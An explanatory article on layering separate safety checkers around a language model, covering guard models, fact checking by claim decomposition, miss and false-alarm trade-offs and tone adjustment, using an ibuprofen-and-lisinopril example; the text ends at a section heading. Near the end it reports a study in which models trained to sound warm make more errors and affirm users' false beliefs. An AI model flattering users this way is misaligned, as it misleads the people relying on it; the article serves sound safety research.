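# Combining separate safety checkers around a language model

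## Why safety checks are split into separate modules

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. Companies that offer one to the public usually surround it with other programs, commonly called guardrails, that check what goes in and what comes out. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers for harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output and, for models that run code or call tools, a monitor that can stop an action.

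Here, a checker is any separate module that examines a request, a draft answer or both, and returns a verdict, a score or a rewritten text. A guard model is a checker that is itself a language model, trained or prompted to classify text against a safety policy. Most large deployments now use several checkers at once. Industrial practice "has converged on a layered defense-in-depth architecture", according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), though the evidence that such layers work is mostly empirical and few come with any guarantee. Whether several narrow checkers protect a user better than one broad one, and with what drawbacks, depends a good deal on how they are combined.

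### From request to checked answer

Write x for the request and y for the draft that the model produces from it. A checker G then turns the draft into the text that the user receives:

y' = G(y)

The notation follows *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). In the simplest case, G computes a risk score S(y) and compares it with a threshold τ. If S(y) is at or below τ, y' is the draft unchanged. If S(y) is above τ, the user gets nothing or a stock refusal.

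The formula leaves out the request, which often affects whether a draft is safe. For example, "yes, two a day is fine" can't be judged without knowing two of what. The guard that Amer and colleagues define therefore takes both the request and the output, and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. Other checkers examine the request alone, before any draft exists. In a system with several checkers, a separate program called the orchestrator controls which of them run, in what order, and what happens to their verdicts.

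### The ibuprofen question

Suppose a person who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is fine for back pain. The assistant drafts this reply: "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for back pain. It does not affect your blood pressure." The draft is wrong, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.

The draft is plausible because part of it is right, but its unqualified "yes" is wrong for this person. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US regulator's text for non-prescription packets, lists backache among the drug's uses. It also carries warnings for people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor first, and for people on any other drug to ask a doctor or pharmacist. In Britain, the NHS's *Lisinopril* page includes "painkillers, such as ibuprofen" among the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril.

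The second sentence is false. Ibuprofen can cause or worsen high blood pressure, according to PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' prescription label, *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025). That label also lists people on ACE inhibitors, the class that includes lisinopril, among those at greatest risk of a kidney reaction. The lisinopril label reproduced by DrugCentral, a drug database, adds that painkillers of ibuprofen's type may weaken lisinopril's effect. The size of that effect is less clear. In a trial of 36 patients mentioned on the label, lisinopril lowered blood pressure less when taken with a related painkiller, indomethacin, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good answer would be closer to "ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take it, and here is why" than to "never".

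Four checkers will examine this draft:

- a fact checker, which takes single claims out of the answer and tests them against sources;
- a tone checker, which measures and adjusts how the answer sounds;
- a panel of simulated readers, language models told to respond as described people, which predicts how such people will take the text;
- a harm classifier, which flags forbidden content and which developers may train from a written constitution.

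### What a checker can do, and when

The bluntest action is to block. In NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails, a check on the user's input can reject it, which stops all further processing, according to NVIDIA's description in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Blocking suits a request for a weapon recipe, but it works poorly for the ibuprofen question, because a person with a sore back who gets no answer may take the tablets anyway.

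A checker can also score text and leave another component to act on the scores. *PGuard* (2026) describes a checker that returns a probability for each risk category at every position in the text, and flags a position when any probability passes its category's threshold. A strict deployment and a lenient one can use the same scores with different thresholds.

Rewriting changes the text itself, as when NVIDIA's checks mask sensitive data. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, which sends any draft that scores below a set level to a safety-tuned model, along with a note of which qualities failed and why. With the note, the model doesn't have to guess what is wrong, so it could keep the useful part of the ibuprofen draft and fix the sentence about blood pressure.

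Finally, a checker can advise by attaching a warning or recommendation without changing the text. The advice may go to the model, the user or a human reviewer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that guards for agents, which are models that take actions as well as write, mostly return a yes or a no and pass every hard case to the user. It proposes a three-way decision to execute, ask or refuse. Asking is also an attractive option for the lisinopril patient, because the answer depends on age and kidney trouble and the assistant has no information about either.

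A checker's timing limits what it can do. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety system for small language models, separates four decisions by the earliest point at which the system can make them. When a request arrives, the system must admit or reject it. Before generating anything, it must choose a handling policy and, for questions of fact, establish whether it has enough evidence to ground an answer. It can decide whether to release an answer only once a draft exists. An early check saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but it cannot catch a fault that first appears in the draft, as in the ibuprofen example, where the question itself is harmless.

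Some checkers run while the model is still writing. In *CARE* (2025), the system holds the newest stretch of text in a buffer while a guard model checks the request together with everything written so far. If the guard model returns "unsafe", the system deletes the buffered text before the user sees it, rewinds the language model's internal state by the same number of steps and generates that stretch again. A check on the finished draft can use the whole text, but it makes the user wait.

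Developers also run checkers over large sets of stored requests before release, then fix the model or its instructions based on what the checkers flag. Speed matters much less in testing, so a checker that is too slow for live conversation may still be useful there.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a bad answer that a checker lets through, and the miss rate is the share of bad answers it lets through. A false alarm is a good answer, or a harmless request, that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. Both rates depend on the checker's threshold, and lowering one usually raises the other. The invented counts below show one checker at three thresholds, on 1,000 drafts, 100 bad and 900 good.

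| Threshold | Bad drafts flagged | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 45 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 180 | 4% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 removes 26 misses and adds 171 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and on how common bad drafts are, and the table overstates how common they are. If only one draft in 1,000 were bad, the checker at the middle threshold would correctly flag 88 out of 100,000 drafts and wrongly flag 4,995, so about one flag in 58 would be right.

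Besides misses and false alarms, Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, consider how much usefulness an answer loses in filtering and how much delay the checks add. Their "no free lunch" hypothesis is that any attempt to reduce misses must increase false alarms, loss of usefulness or delay. This is almost true by definition for a single checker with an adjustable threshold. It is less obviously true across different checkers, because a better one can produce both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Much of the hope for specialised checkers rests on that possibility.

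A guard can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by passing everything. Amer and colleagues proved, however, that if a model can emit any string of text, a guard can avoid both only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always settle whether a text breaks it. If a guard made only finitely many errors, one could list them and correct each by hand, which would give an algorithm that decides the policy. So if no such algorithm exists, every guard must make infinitely many errors.

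A program can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no program can decide whether every statement is true, even in arithmetic. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a guard can be wrong on infinitely many possible inputs and still rarely make a mistake in use. The paper's practical conclusion is that a policy about meaning or effect should state which errors it tolerates and at what rate.

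### Checkers and safety training

Developers also try to make the model itself behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it towards answers that people prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, and developers train it on the results. A constitutional classifier, despite its name, is a separate checker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes model-level mitigations, some of which alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training), from system-level mitigations, such as classifiers. A checker does not change the weights of the model it guards. Even *PGuard*, whose checker takes the model's internal activations as input, keeps the underlying model frozen.

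Safety training has the advantage of adding no computation when the model runs. But every change of policy means training the model again, which Islam and Surdeanu (2026) call costly in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, and the trained model gives no reason for a refusal. Zhou and colleagues also cite findings that compressing a model to fit a small device may weaken its safety behaviour, and that anyone with access to the weights can undo the training.

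The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. For example, the external verifier in *AgentTrust* (2026) is meant to catch mistakes that a trained model still makes.

### What splitting buys

The points so far don't justify using several checkers instead of one, since a single guard model could in principle check facts, tone and harm in one pass.

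The best argument for separate modules is that the checks need different data. A fact checker needs drug labels, a harm classifier needs examples of harmful requests, and neither kind of data helps much with the other task. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, a security toolkit that combines a detector for jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), a check that an agent keeps to its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. It is hard to think of one training set that would suit all three.

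A checker can be small if its training data matches the task. Islam and Surdeanu trained a classifier with 304 million parameters on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and it scored 87.7 out of 100 on that collection's test set. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9. But the small classifier's performance did not carry over well to a different collection, ToxicChat, where it scored 61.7, while a model with 770 million parameters trained for ToxicChat scored 82.2.

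Separate modules are also easier to change. Zhou and colleagues keep moderation rules and thresholds in configuration files, so a deployer can revise them without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the rules. If a regulator changed its advice on ibuprofen, a hospital could update the fact checker's sources and leave the tone checker as it was.

Separate modules help auditors for much the same reason. For each decision, *SAFESHIELD* records the stage responsible, the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome, whether the answer was passed or blocked. After a bad answer about lisinopril, an investigator could use these records to find the stage that let it through, which would be much harder with only a single overall verdict.

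The checkers may also belong to different people. A hospital that rents a model through an online service usually cannot retrain it, but the hospital can put its own checks around the model. Islam and Surdeanu note that what counts as acceptable varies with culture, region and organisation. *SaplingGuard* (2026) reports that correction modules from an earlier system, Aligner, can improve models from several developers without changing their parameters.

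### What splitting costs

The most obvious drawback is the computing required. Kuamr and colleagues estimate that checkers built on language models are typically five to ten times slower than simple classifiers, and GuardReasoner, one of the checkers Islam and Surdeanu examined, needs up to 78 gigabytes of graphics memory. A system that calls three or four such models for every answer may use more computing to check the answer than to produce it.

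Each added checker also raises false alarms of its own, and these accumulate. It may not catch what the others miss, because checkers can share blind spots.

Separate modules can also fail to pass information to each other, a fault that a single checker would not have. Zhou and colleagues tested this by leaving the individual safeguards working but withholding from the final release check the evidence that an earlier stage had gathered. The accuracy of release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. For the ibuprofen draft, the equivalent fault would be finding the right drug label but never passing it to the module that approves the answer.

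## Checking the facts in an answer

In the ibuprofen example, the fact checker has to find a false sentence in a short reply that sounds reasonable. Most fact checkers for long answers use a method called decompose-then-verify. They break the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false, then look for evidence on each claim and label the claim. Two early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), set the pattern. FActScore checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, while SAFE used web search. Later systems follow the same steps, but many split the answer into larger pieces or search less often, and some train the steps together.

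### From draft to verdict

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes how a decomposer, usually a language model, breaks an answer into claims. The decomposer reads the answer one sentence at a time, along with the user's question and the two sentences on either side. It drops any sentence that contains nothing that evidence could confirm or refute. It rewrites the others to stand alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of a drug. Before splitting a sentence into minimal claims, it notes the relations that the meaning depends on, such as cause, time and negation, so that the claims preserve them. The order of these steps varies between systems.

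A retrieval module then searches for passages about each claim, in a fixed collection or on the web. A verifier, often another language model, compares the claim with the passages. Some verifiers return only "supported" or "not supported". Others distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims for which no evidence was found. This is useful because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim without evidence may only need more searching.

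With the drug labels and the NHS page from the first section as evidence, the draft should go through the steps like this:

| Step | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Ibuprofen is fine for back pain. | It does not affect your blood pressure. |
| Make self-contained | Ibuprofen is fine for back pain in a person who takes lisinopril. | Ibuprofen does not affect the blood pressure of a person who takes lisinopril. |
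| Keep or drop | Keep, reading "fine" as "safe to take without asking anyone" | Keep |
| Retrieve | People on any other drug should ask a doctor or pharmacist first; ibuprofen may not mix well with lisinopril | Ibuprofen can cause or worsen high blood pressure |
| Label | Not supported | Contradicted |

The result depends on how the decomposer rewrites the first sentence. If it leaves out lisinopril, the claim stays "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain". Retrieval then finds backache among the uses on the FDA's packet label, and the verifier returns "supported". Each later module works correctly on the text it receives, but the checker still approves advice that is wrong for this patient.

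Dropping sentences also carries a risk. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) filters out subjective comments and imperatives because neither is true or false. But in a medical answer, an imperative such as "take two tablets every four hours" could easily be the most dangerous sentence. A medical checker would do better to turn instructions into claims ("two tablets every four hours is a safe dose") before filtering.

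### Adding up the claims

The usual way to summarise the labels is factual precision. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of all claims checked, then

factual precision = S / N

The ibuprofen draft scores 0/2, or 1/2 if the decomposer omits the mention of lisinopril. If the assistant adds eight true sentences about ibuprofen's uses and storage, the score rises to 8/10, or 9/10 with that omission, even though the advice is just as dangerous.

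Precision also favours short answers, because it doesn't penalise omissions. "Ibuprofen is a painkiller" scores 1/1 but doesn't help the patient. A careful reply that explains the interaction, the kidney risk and the alternatives makes more claims, so it has more chances to lose points. Developers who train or select a model on precision will therefore push it towards brief answers made of statements that are unlikely to be wrong.

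The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that the same text will get different scores if two decomposers split it into different numbers of claims.

Magomere and colleagues use stricter rules. For a single sentence, they require the verifier to support every claim. For a whole answer, they take the harmonic mean of the verifier's probabilities, which is N divided by the sum of 1/p over the N claims, and pass the answer if the result is above 0.5. Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply. Nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.86 but a harmonic mean of 0.34, so the answer fails. However, a long enough answer can still pass with an error in it. With 39 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.66.

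Any average is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release an answer, though it suits comparisons between models over thousands of answers. A safety checker should act on the individual labels and treat a wrong claim about a dose or a drug interaction as more serious than a wrong date.

### Agreement with a document, and truth

Developers use "fact checking" for two different tests. The first, usually called grounding, checks whether a supplied document supports the claim, and the second checks whether the claim is true.

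A grounding check tests whether a source document supports a claim, so it can reject true claims and pass false ones. Suppose a hospital gives its assistant a leaflet on back pain that lists ibuprofen as a treatment but doesn't mention blood pressure. The sentence "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is true, but it fails the check because nothing in the leaflet supports it. If the leaflet wrongly stated that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure, a draft answer repeating that error would pass. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states explicitly that a true claim counts as unsupported if it does not follow from the document.

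Grounding is still worth testing, because models add unsupported statements even when given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara.

The main public test of grounding checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its headline measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore checker, ran it once on all 29,320 test claims and scored 79.5, about the same as the best published system. GauntletScore asks two fast commercial models questions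 about each claim, and calls a slower, more expensive model unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence.

Each of the two fast models, used alone, kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 66% of unsupported ones. The combined system caught 77% of unsupported claims but kept only 82% of supported ones.

Errors are rare in RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, where 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. Based on the published rates, one of the fast models flagged about 1,000 of the unsupported claims and about 1,100 supported ones, so slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. GauntletScore had higher balanced accuracy and caught about 150 more errors, but it raised nearly 1,200 more false alarms. A hospital that sent every flag to a pharmacist might well prefer the lower-scoring model to avoid those extra false alarms.

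The rates also apply to single claims, and answers contain many. If a checker passes each true claim 89% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass all the claims in an answer with eight true claims only 39% of the time (0.89⁸). This is the main drawback of blocking an answer whenever any claim fails. Sending the flagged claim back to the model for correction or a second check would be more practical.

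Checkers with similar headline scores can miss very different numbers of errors. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, gave the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to Jev, an inexpensive model that returns a probability instead of text, and to GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 23.2% | 14.1% |
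| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Sampling error could easily explain the difference in accuracy, but not the difference in misses. At these prices, checking an answer with eight claims costs about 0.04 cents with Jev and about 7 cents with Astra, excluding any cost of finding the documents.

Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a mixed system that accepted Jev's clear verdicts and sent the doubtful claims to Astra. It cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and matched Astra's accuracy, but it missed 19.2% of unsupported claims, and sending Astra randomly chosen claims worked about as well. Jev's probability was more useful for deciding when to abstain. On the 35% of claims where it was most extreme, Jev missed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones. The other 65% would need a different checker or a person.

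### Checking against the web

When no one supplies a document, the checker has to find its own evidence. SAFE searched separately for every claim, which is slow and repetitive because claims about the same drug or person lead to the same pages. VeriScore (2024) checked only claims that could be verified. FIRE (2025) searched repeatedly until it could judge a claim, and VeriFastScore (2025) searched for evidence sentence by sentence and used one trained model to extract and label the claims together.

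*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to run the whole process. The model groups claims about the same subject. If it rates its confidence in every claim in a group as high, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it makes one search for the group and keeps a short note of the results for later claims. The paper compared the model with the older systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. In the table, macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. The search counts are averages over FaStFact-Bench and a second set.

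| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

EAVer makes far fewer searches. It missed only negligibly fewer unsupported claims than VeriFastScore here, and slightly more on the second test set (41.6% against 38.3%). Every system in the table passed more than a third of the unsupported claims, which is a concern for anyone planning to use one as the only safeguard.

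*ElementCheck* tackles the same problem by splitting sentences only where it seems necessary. The system maps the links a sentence makes between names and things. If the map is compact and connected, the verifier judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the verifier judges each link, and the system rewrites the uncertain parts as new claims and searches again. To test the system, Wang and colleagues traced the human-labelled claims in FaStFact-Bench back to their original sentences, which gave 5,020 checked sentences from 380 responses.

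On 2,468 sentences that all three systems were able to check, ElementCheck did no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8 against 74.4 in balanced accuracy). It did better when the task also required telling contradicted sentences from unproven ones (57.1 against 51.8). With the same underlying model, ElementCheck made 21 searches and 26 model calls per response, compared with about 94 and 125 for SAFE.

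Even the cheaper systems add a good deal to the cost of an answer. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote false news articles and a search agent checked them. Checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing. More elaborate agents are not necessarily worth the extra cost. For checking citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that agents cost two to five times as much as a single model call without a matching gain in accuracy.

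Delay varies even more than cost. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of multi-step model systems, found that adding one verifier could make a task take up to 28.9 times as long. In *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks the references in scientific papers, the model took up to 6.3 minutes per paper to extract and judge claims. *VERITYGATE* (2026) uses fixed rules to compare claims with structured data, and checks a typical set of 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second.

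This suggests that the assistant in the example should use a stored collection of drug labels and a small verifier during the conversation. Web search is better suited to testing before release.

### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer too finely produces claims that are trivial or have lost their context. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Splitting too little is also a problem. The DyDecomp system produced only 1.7 claims per input, and on one set of long answers it caught 8% of the unsupported ones, apparently because searching for a large mixed claim seldom turns up evidence against one part of it.

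Magomere and colleagues trained a decomposer with 8 billion parameters to find the right size for claims. They rewarded it for well-formed claims and for claims that led a particular verifier to the correct label. It produced 8.1 claims on average and reached a macro-F1 of 71.8 across six tests, compared with 65.5 for FActScore's method and 71.1 for a model with 405 billion parameters that had not been trained this way.

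The gain depends partly on that verifier. Pairing the decomposer with a different one lowered macro-F1 on the longest answers from 59.2 to 18.7. One argument for separate modules is that a developer can replace one and leave the others alone. This result weakens that argument, because a developer who replaces the verifier has to test the decomposer again.

A decomposer can also silently correct an error. Huang gives the example of a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty, which a decomposer might restate with his correct date of birth. The verifier would then label the claim as supported, but the user would still receive the false version. The same would happen if a decomposer turned "does not affect your blood pressure" into "may affect your blood pressure". A simple precaution is to check that each claim follows from the original sentence before looking for evidence.

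The evidence on whether splitting helps overall is mixed, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact checking. The survey found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a split preserves truth.

### True claims that mislead together

The lisinopril patient could instead have received this reply: "Ibuprofen relieves back pain. You can buy it without a prescription. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure." All three claims are true, so any fact checker that checks them one at a time will pass them. But a patient who asked whether the two drugs can be taken together will probably read the reply as a yes.

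*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that this is a weakness of logic-based checkers in general. They accept any claim that validly follows from trusted premises, but people infer more from a text than its premises support. *SoK* agrees that this limits formal methods, but adds that the objection applies less to arithmetic claims. VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to test financial claims against filed accounts, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

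A partial remedy is to write out the answer the reply implies ("a person who takes lisinopril can safely take ibuprofen") and check it as a separate claim. This works when the user asked a direct question, but it is much harder when the misleading impression comes from emphasis or omission.

### Weak evidence

The clearest measurements of how retrieval fails come from medicine. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on long answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the errors. For each claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the ten most relevant passages from a collection of 30.3 million. With the best of four retrieval methods, the model caught only 25.6% of the errors the clinicians had confirmed. The same setup caught 81.4% of the errors in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research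 articles.

Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" as flags raised the share of errors caught to 55.8%, but more than half of all flags were then wrong. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens but still caught 25.6% of errors. Searching Google instead of the medical collection lowered the share caught to 17.4%.

Much of the trouble came from the retrieved passages. Huang and colleagues had another model grade them on relevance, patient group, trustworthiness, whether they supported or contradicted the claim, and whether the text was badly cut off. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages were good on all five criteria. Many covered the right topic but a different group of patients, or mentioned the topic without supporting or contradicting the claim. Even a good passage may need interpretation. In one of their examples, a verifier might have to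 compare the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours with a dose given in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

Giving a fact-checker more search results does not reliably help it catch unsupported sentences. In an experiment with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues doubled the search results from 10 to 20, and the share of unsupported sentences caught fell from 16% to 11%. When they went back to 10 results and added a second, targeted search for the uncertain parts, the share rose to 52%. This suggests that when searches are limited, it is better to use them on doubtful claims than to retrieve more pages for every claim.

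### A verifier with the writer's errors

A verifier without good evidence relies on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested several models as checkers without search. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in the other, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B passed about 89% in both. Using a different model as the verifier helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of 495 claims, about three times as many as independent errors would produce.

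*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 400 complex claims and compared how well they split each claim, gathered evidence, and reached and explained a verdict. A panel of four models judged pairs of outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate verdicts, at 66.5%, but came fourth overall, while DeepSeek-R1 came second overall with 55.1% accuracy.

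Lin and colleagues conclude that verdict accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of a fact checker. This is fair, but the overall ranking rewards explanations that other models rate highly, and the panel's joint vote matched human judges only 75% of the time. When a checker decides whether a patient sees an answer, accurate verdicts matter more than good explanations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

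When the same study reversed the meaning of 85 claims that every model had judged correctly, average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked claims on which no model had failed. But a verifier that relied on the facts behind a true claim should usually reject its opposite, so the size of the drop suggests that some of the correct verdicts came from familiar wording. A verifier that relies on wording could wrongly accept "Ibuprofen does not affect your blood pressure", for example, because it differs by one word from a true statement that appears in many medical texts.

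## Measuring and adjusting tone

Even if a fact checker corrects every claim in the ibuprofen draft, the patient may still get the wrong idea, because people also respond to an answer's tone. Tone includes several properties that can vary separately, and each carries its own risk.

| Property | What it covers | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Insults, contempt, threats | "You should have read the leaflet." | Distress |
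| Warmth | Friendliness and goodwill | "Sorry about your back! Don't worry." | False reassurance |
| Formality | Distance, technical vocabulary | "Concomitant use warrants consultation." | The patient misses the warning |
| Expressed certainty | How sure the answer sounds | "Yes, ibuprofen is fine." | Overtrust |
| Flattery | Praise or agreement regardless of merit | "You're right, it's only a painkiller." | A mistaken belief gets stronger |

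The draft from the first section would pass any test for hostility, but it sounds too certain. The flat "yes" gives the patient no reason to ask a pharmacist. Softer wording wouldn't be enough to fix it, because "It probably doesn't affect your blood pressure" is still false. Whether an answer sounds too certain depends on the evidence behind it, so a tone checker given only the text can't determine this.

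A reply can be warm and still disagree with the user, though warmth and flattery are easy to confuse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. It defines sycophancy, a form of flattery, as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

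### Detectors

A tone detector takes a text, sometimes with the request that prompted it, and returns a score for each property. Many detectors are trained classifiers, such as Perspective API, a widely used one for hostility that Google's Jigsaw unit built to help websites moderate comments. By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service closes on December 31, 2026, and the official notice, Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, offers no direct help with migration. Developers who depend on it will need a new classifier and new thresholds, because another classifier will score the same text differently.

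A language model can also score a text against a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Changing a rubric is easier than collecting new training examples, but every check needs a call to a language model.

SocioT Warmth, the metric that Ibrahim and colleagues used, needs neither a rubric nor labelled examples. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimates how likely a text y is after a friendly opening and after a distant one. In simplified form:

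warmth(y) = log P(y | "My friend said") − log P(y | "The stranger said")

The full metric uses four close relationships (friend, lover, mentor and idol) and four distant ones (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator). It takes little compute because GPT-2 only has to read the text.

### Agreement with human ratings

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared several empathy detectors with human raters. Three to five people rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5, and the median ratings determined which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the same reply 80% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 78%. A much smaller model, which the researchers trained on about 45,000 texts, also reached 78%, so a small classifier can do about as well as a large judge on this task.

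SocioT Warmth agreed with people on only 31% of pairs of replies, partly because warmth and empathy are different. Shi and colleagues also report that earlier metrics are sensitive to length, and half of their comparisons paired an empathetic reply with a short neutral one. The metric may still detect a shift in average warmth across thousands of answers, but it seems poorly suited to judging a single draft.

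The human raters used the scale very differently, but they tended to agree on which of two replies was more empathetic. This is a problem for a checker that compares one draft with a fixed threshold, but less so for a rewriter, which can compare the text before and after.

Shi and colleagues trained and tested their detectors mainly on English text and warn that the scores may not carry over to other languages or cultures. They could also fail to carry over between dialects, since wording that is curt in one may be ordinary in another. A hospital would do well to collect ratings from its own patients before setting a threshold.

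Flattery detectors can mistake kindness for agreement. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of warm replies that the scorer in ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy test, flags but the *FIGS* judge clears. One reply sympathises with a user who gave a job candidate false hope before managers changed course, then tells the user to own the error. To separate warmth from agreement, *FIGS* uses pairs of replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. One reply reaches the conclusion that the facts support, and the other endorses the user's view. A good detector should flag only the second.

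### Adjusters

The adjuster is the half of the module that changes the tone. Developers have three main ways to build one without retraining the model.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A description of the tone, placed before the request | A draft in that tone | A longer prompt |
| Rewriting | The finished draft, perhaps with the detector's scores | A new text | A second round of generation, and a longer wait |
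| Steering | The model's activations as it writes | Altered activations, which lead to a different draft | Little computation, but access to the model's internals |

Steering works by adding a fixed vector to the activations at some layer of the model:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with the tone, and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on matched warm and cold texts and take the difference between the average activations for each set. A hospital that rents its model through an online service usually can't do this, so it has to rely on instructions or rewriting.

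### Warmer models and factual errors

The most detailed evidence on how tone affects content comes from a training experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

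The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. On its page about the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, while a warm one might call coughing an interesting response.

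Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points. Most did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. When three of the models were trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations, the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that the warm style caused most of the increase in errors.

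Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A tone module can therefore affect a model's accuracy even without changing its weights.

### Was warmth the cause?

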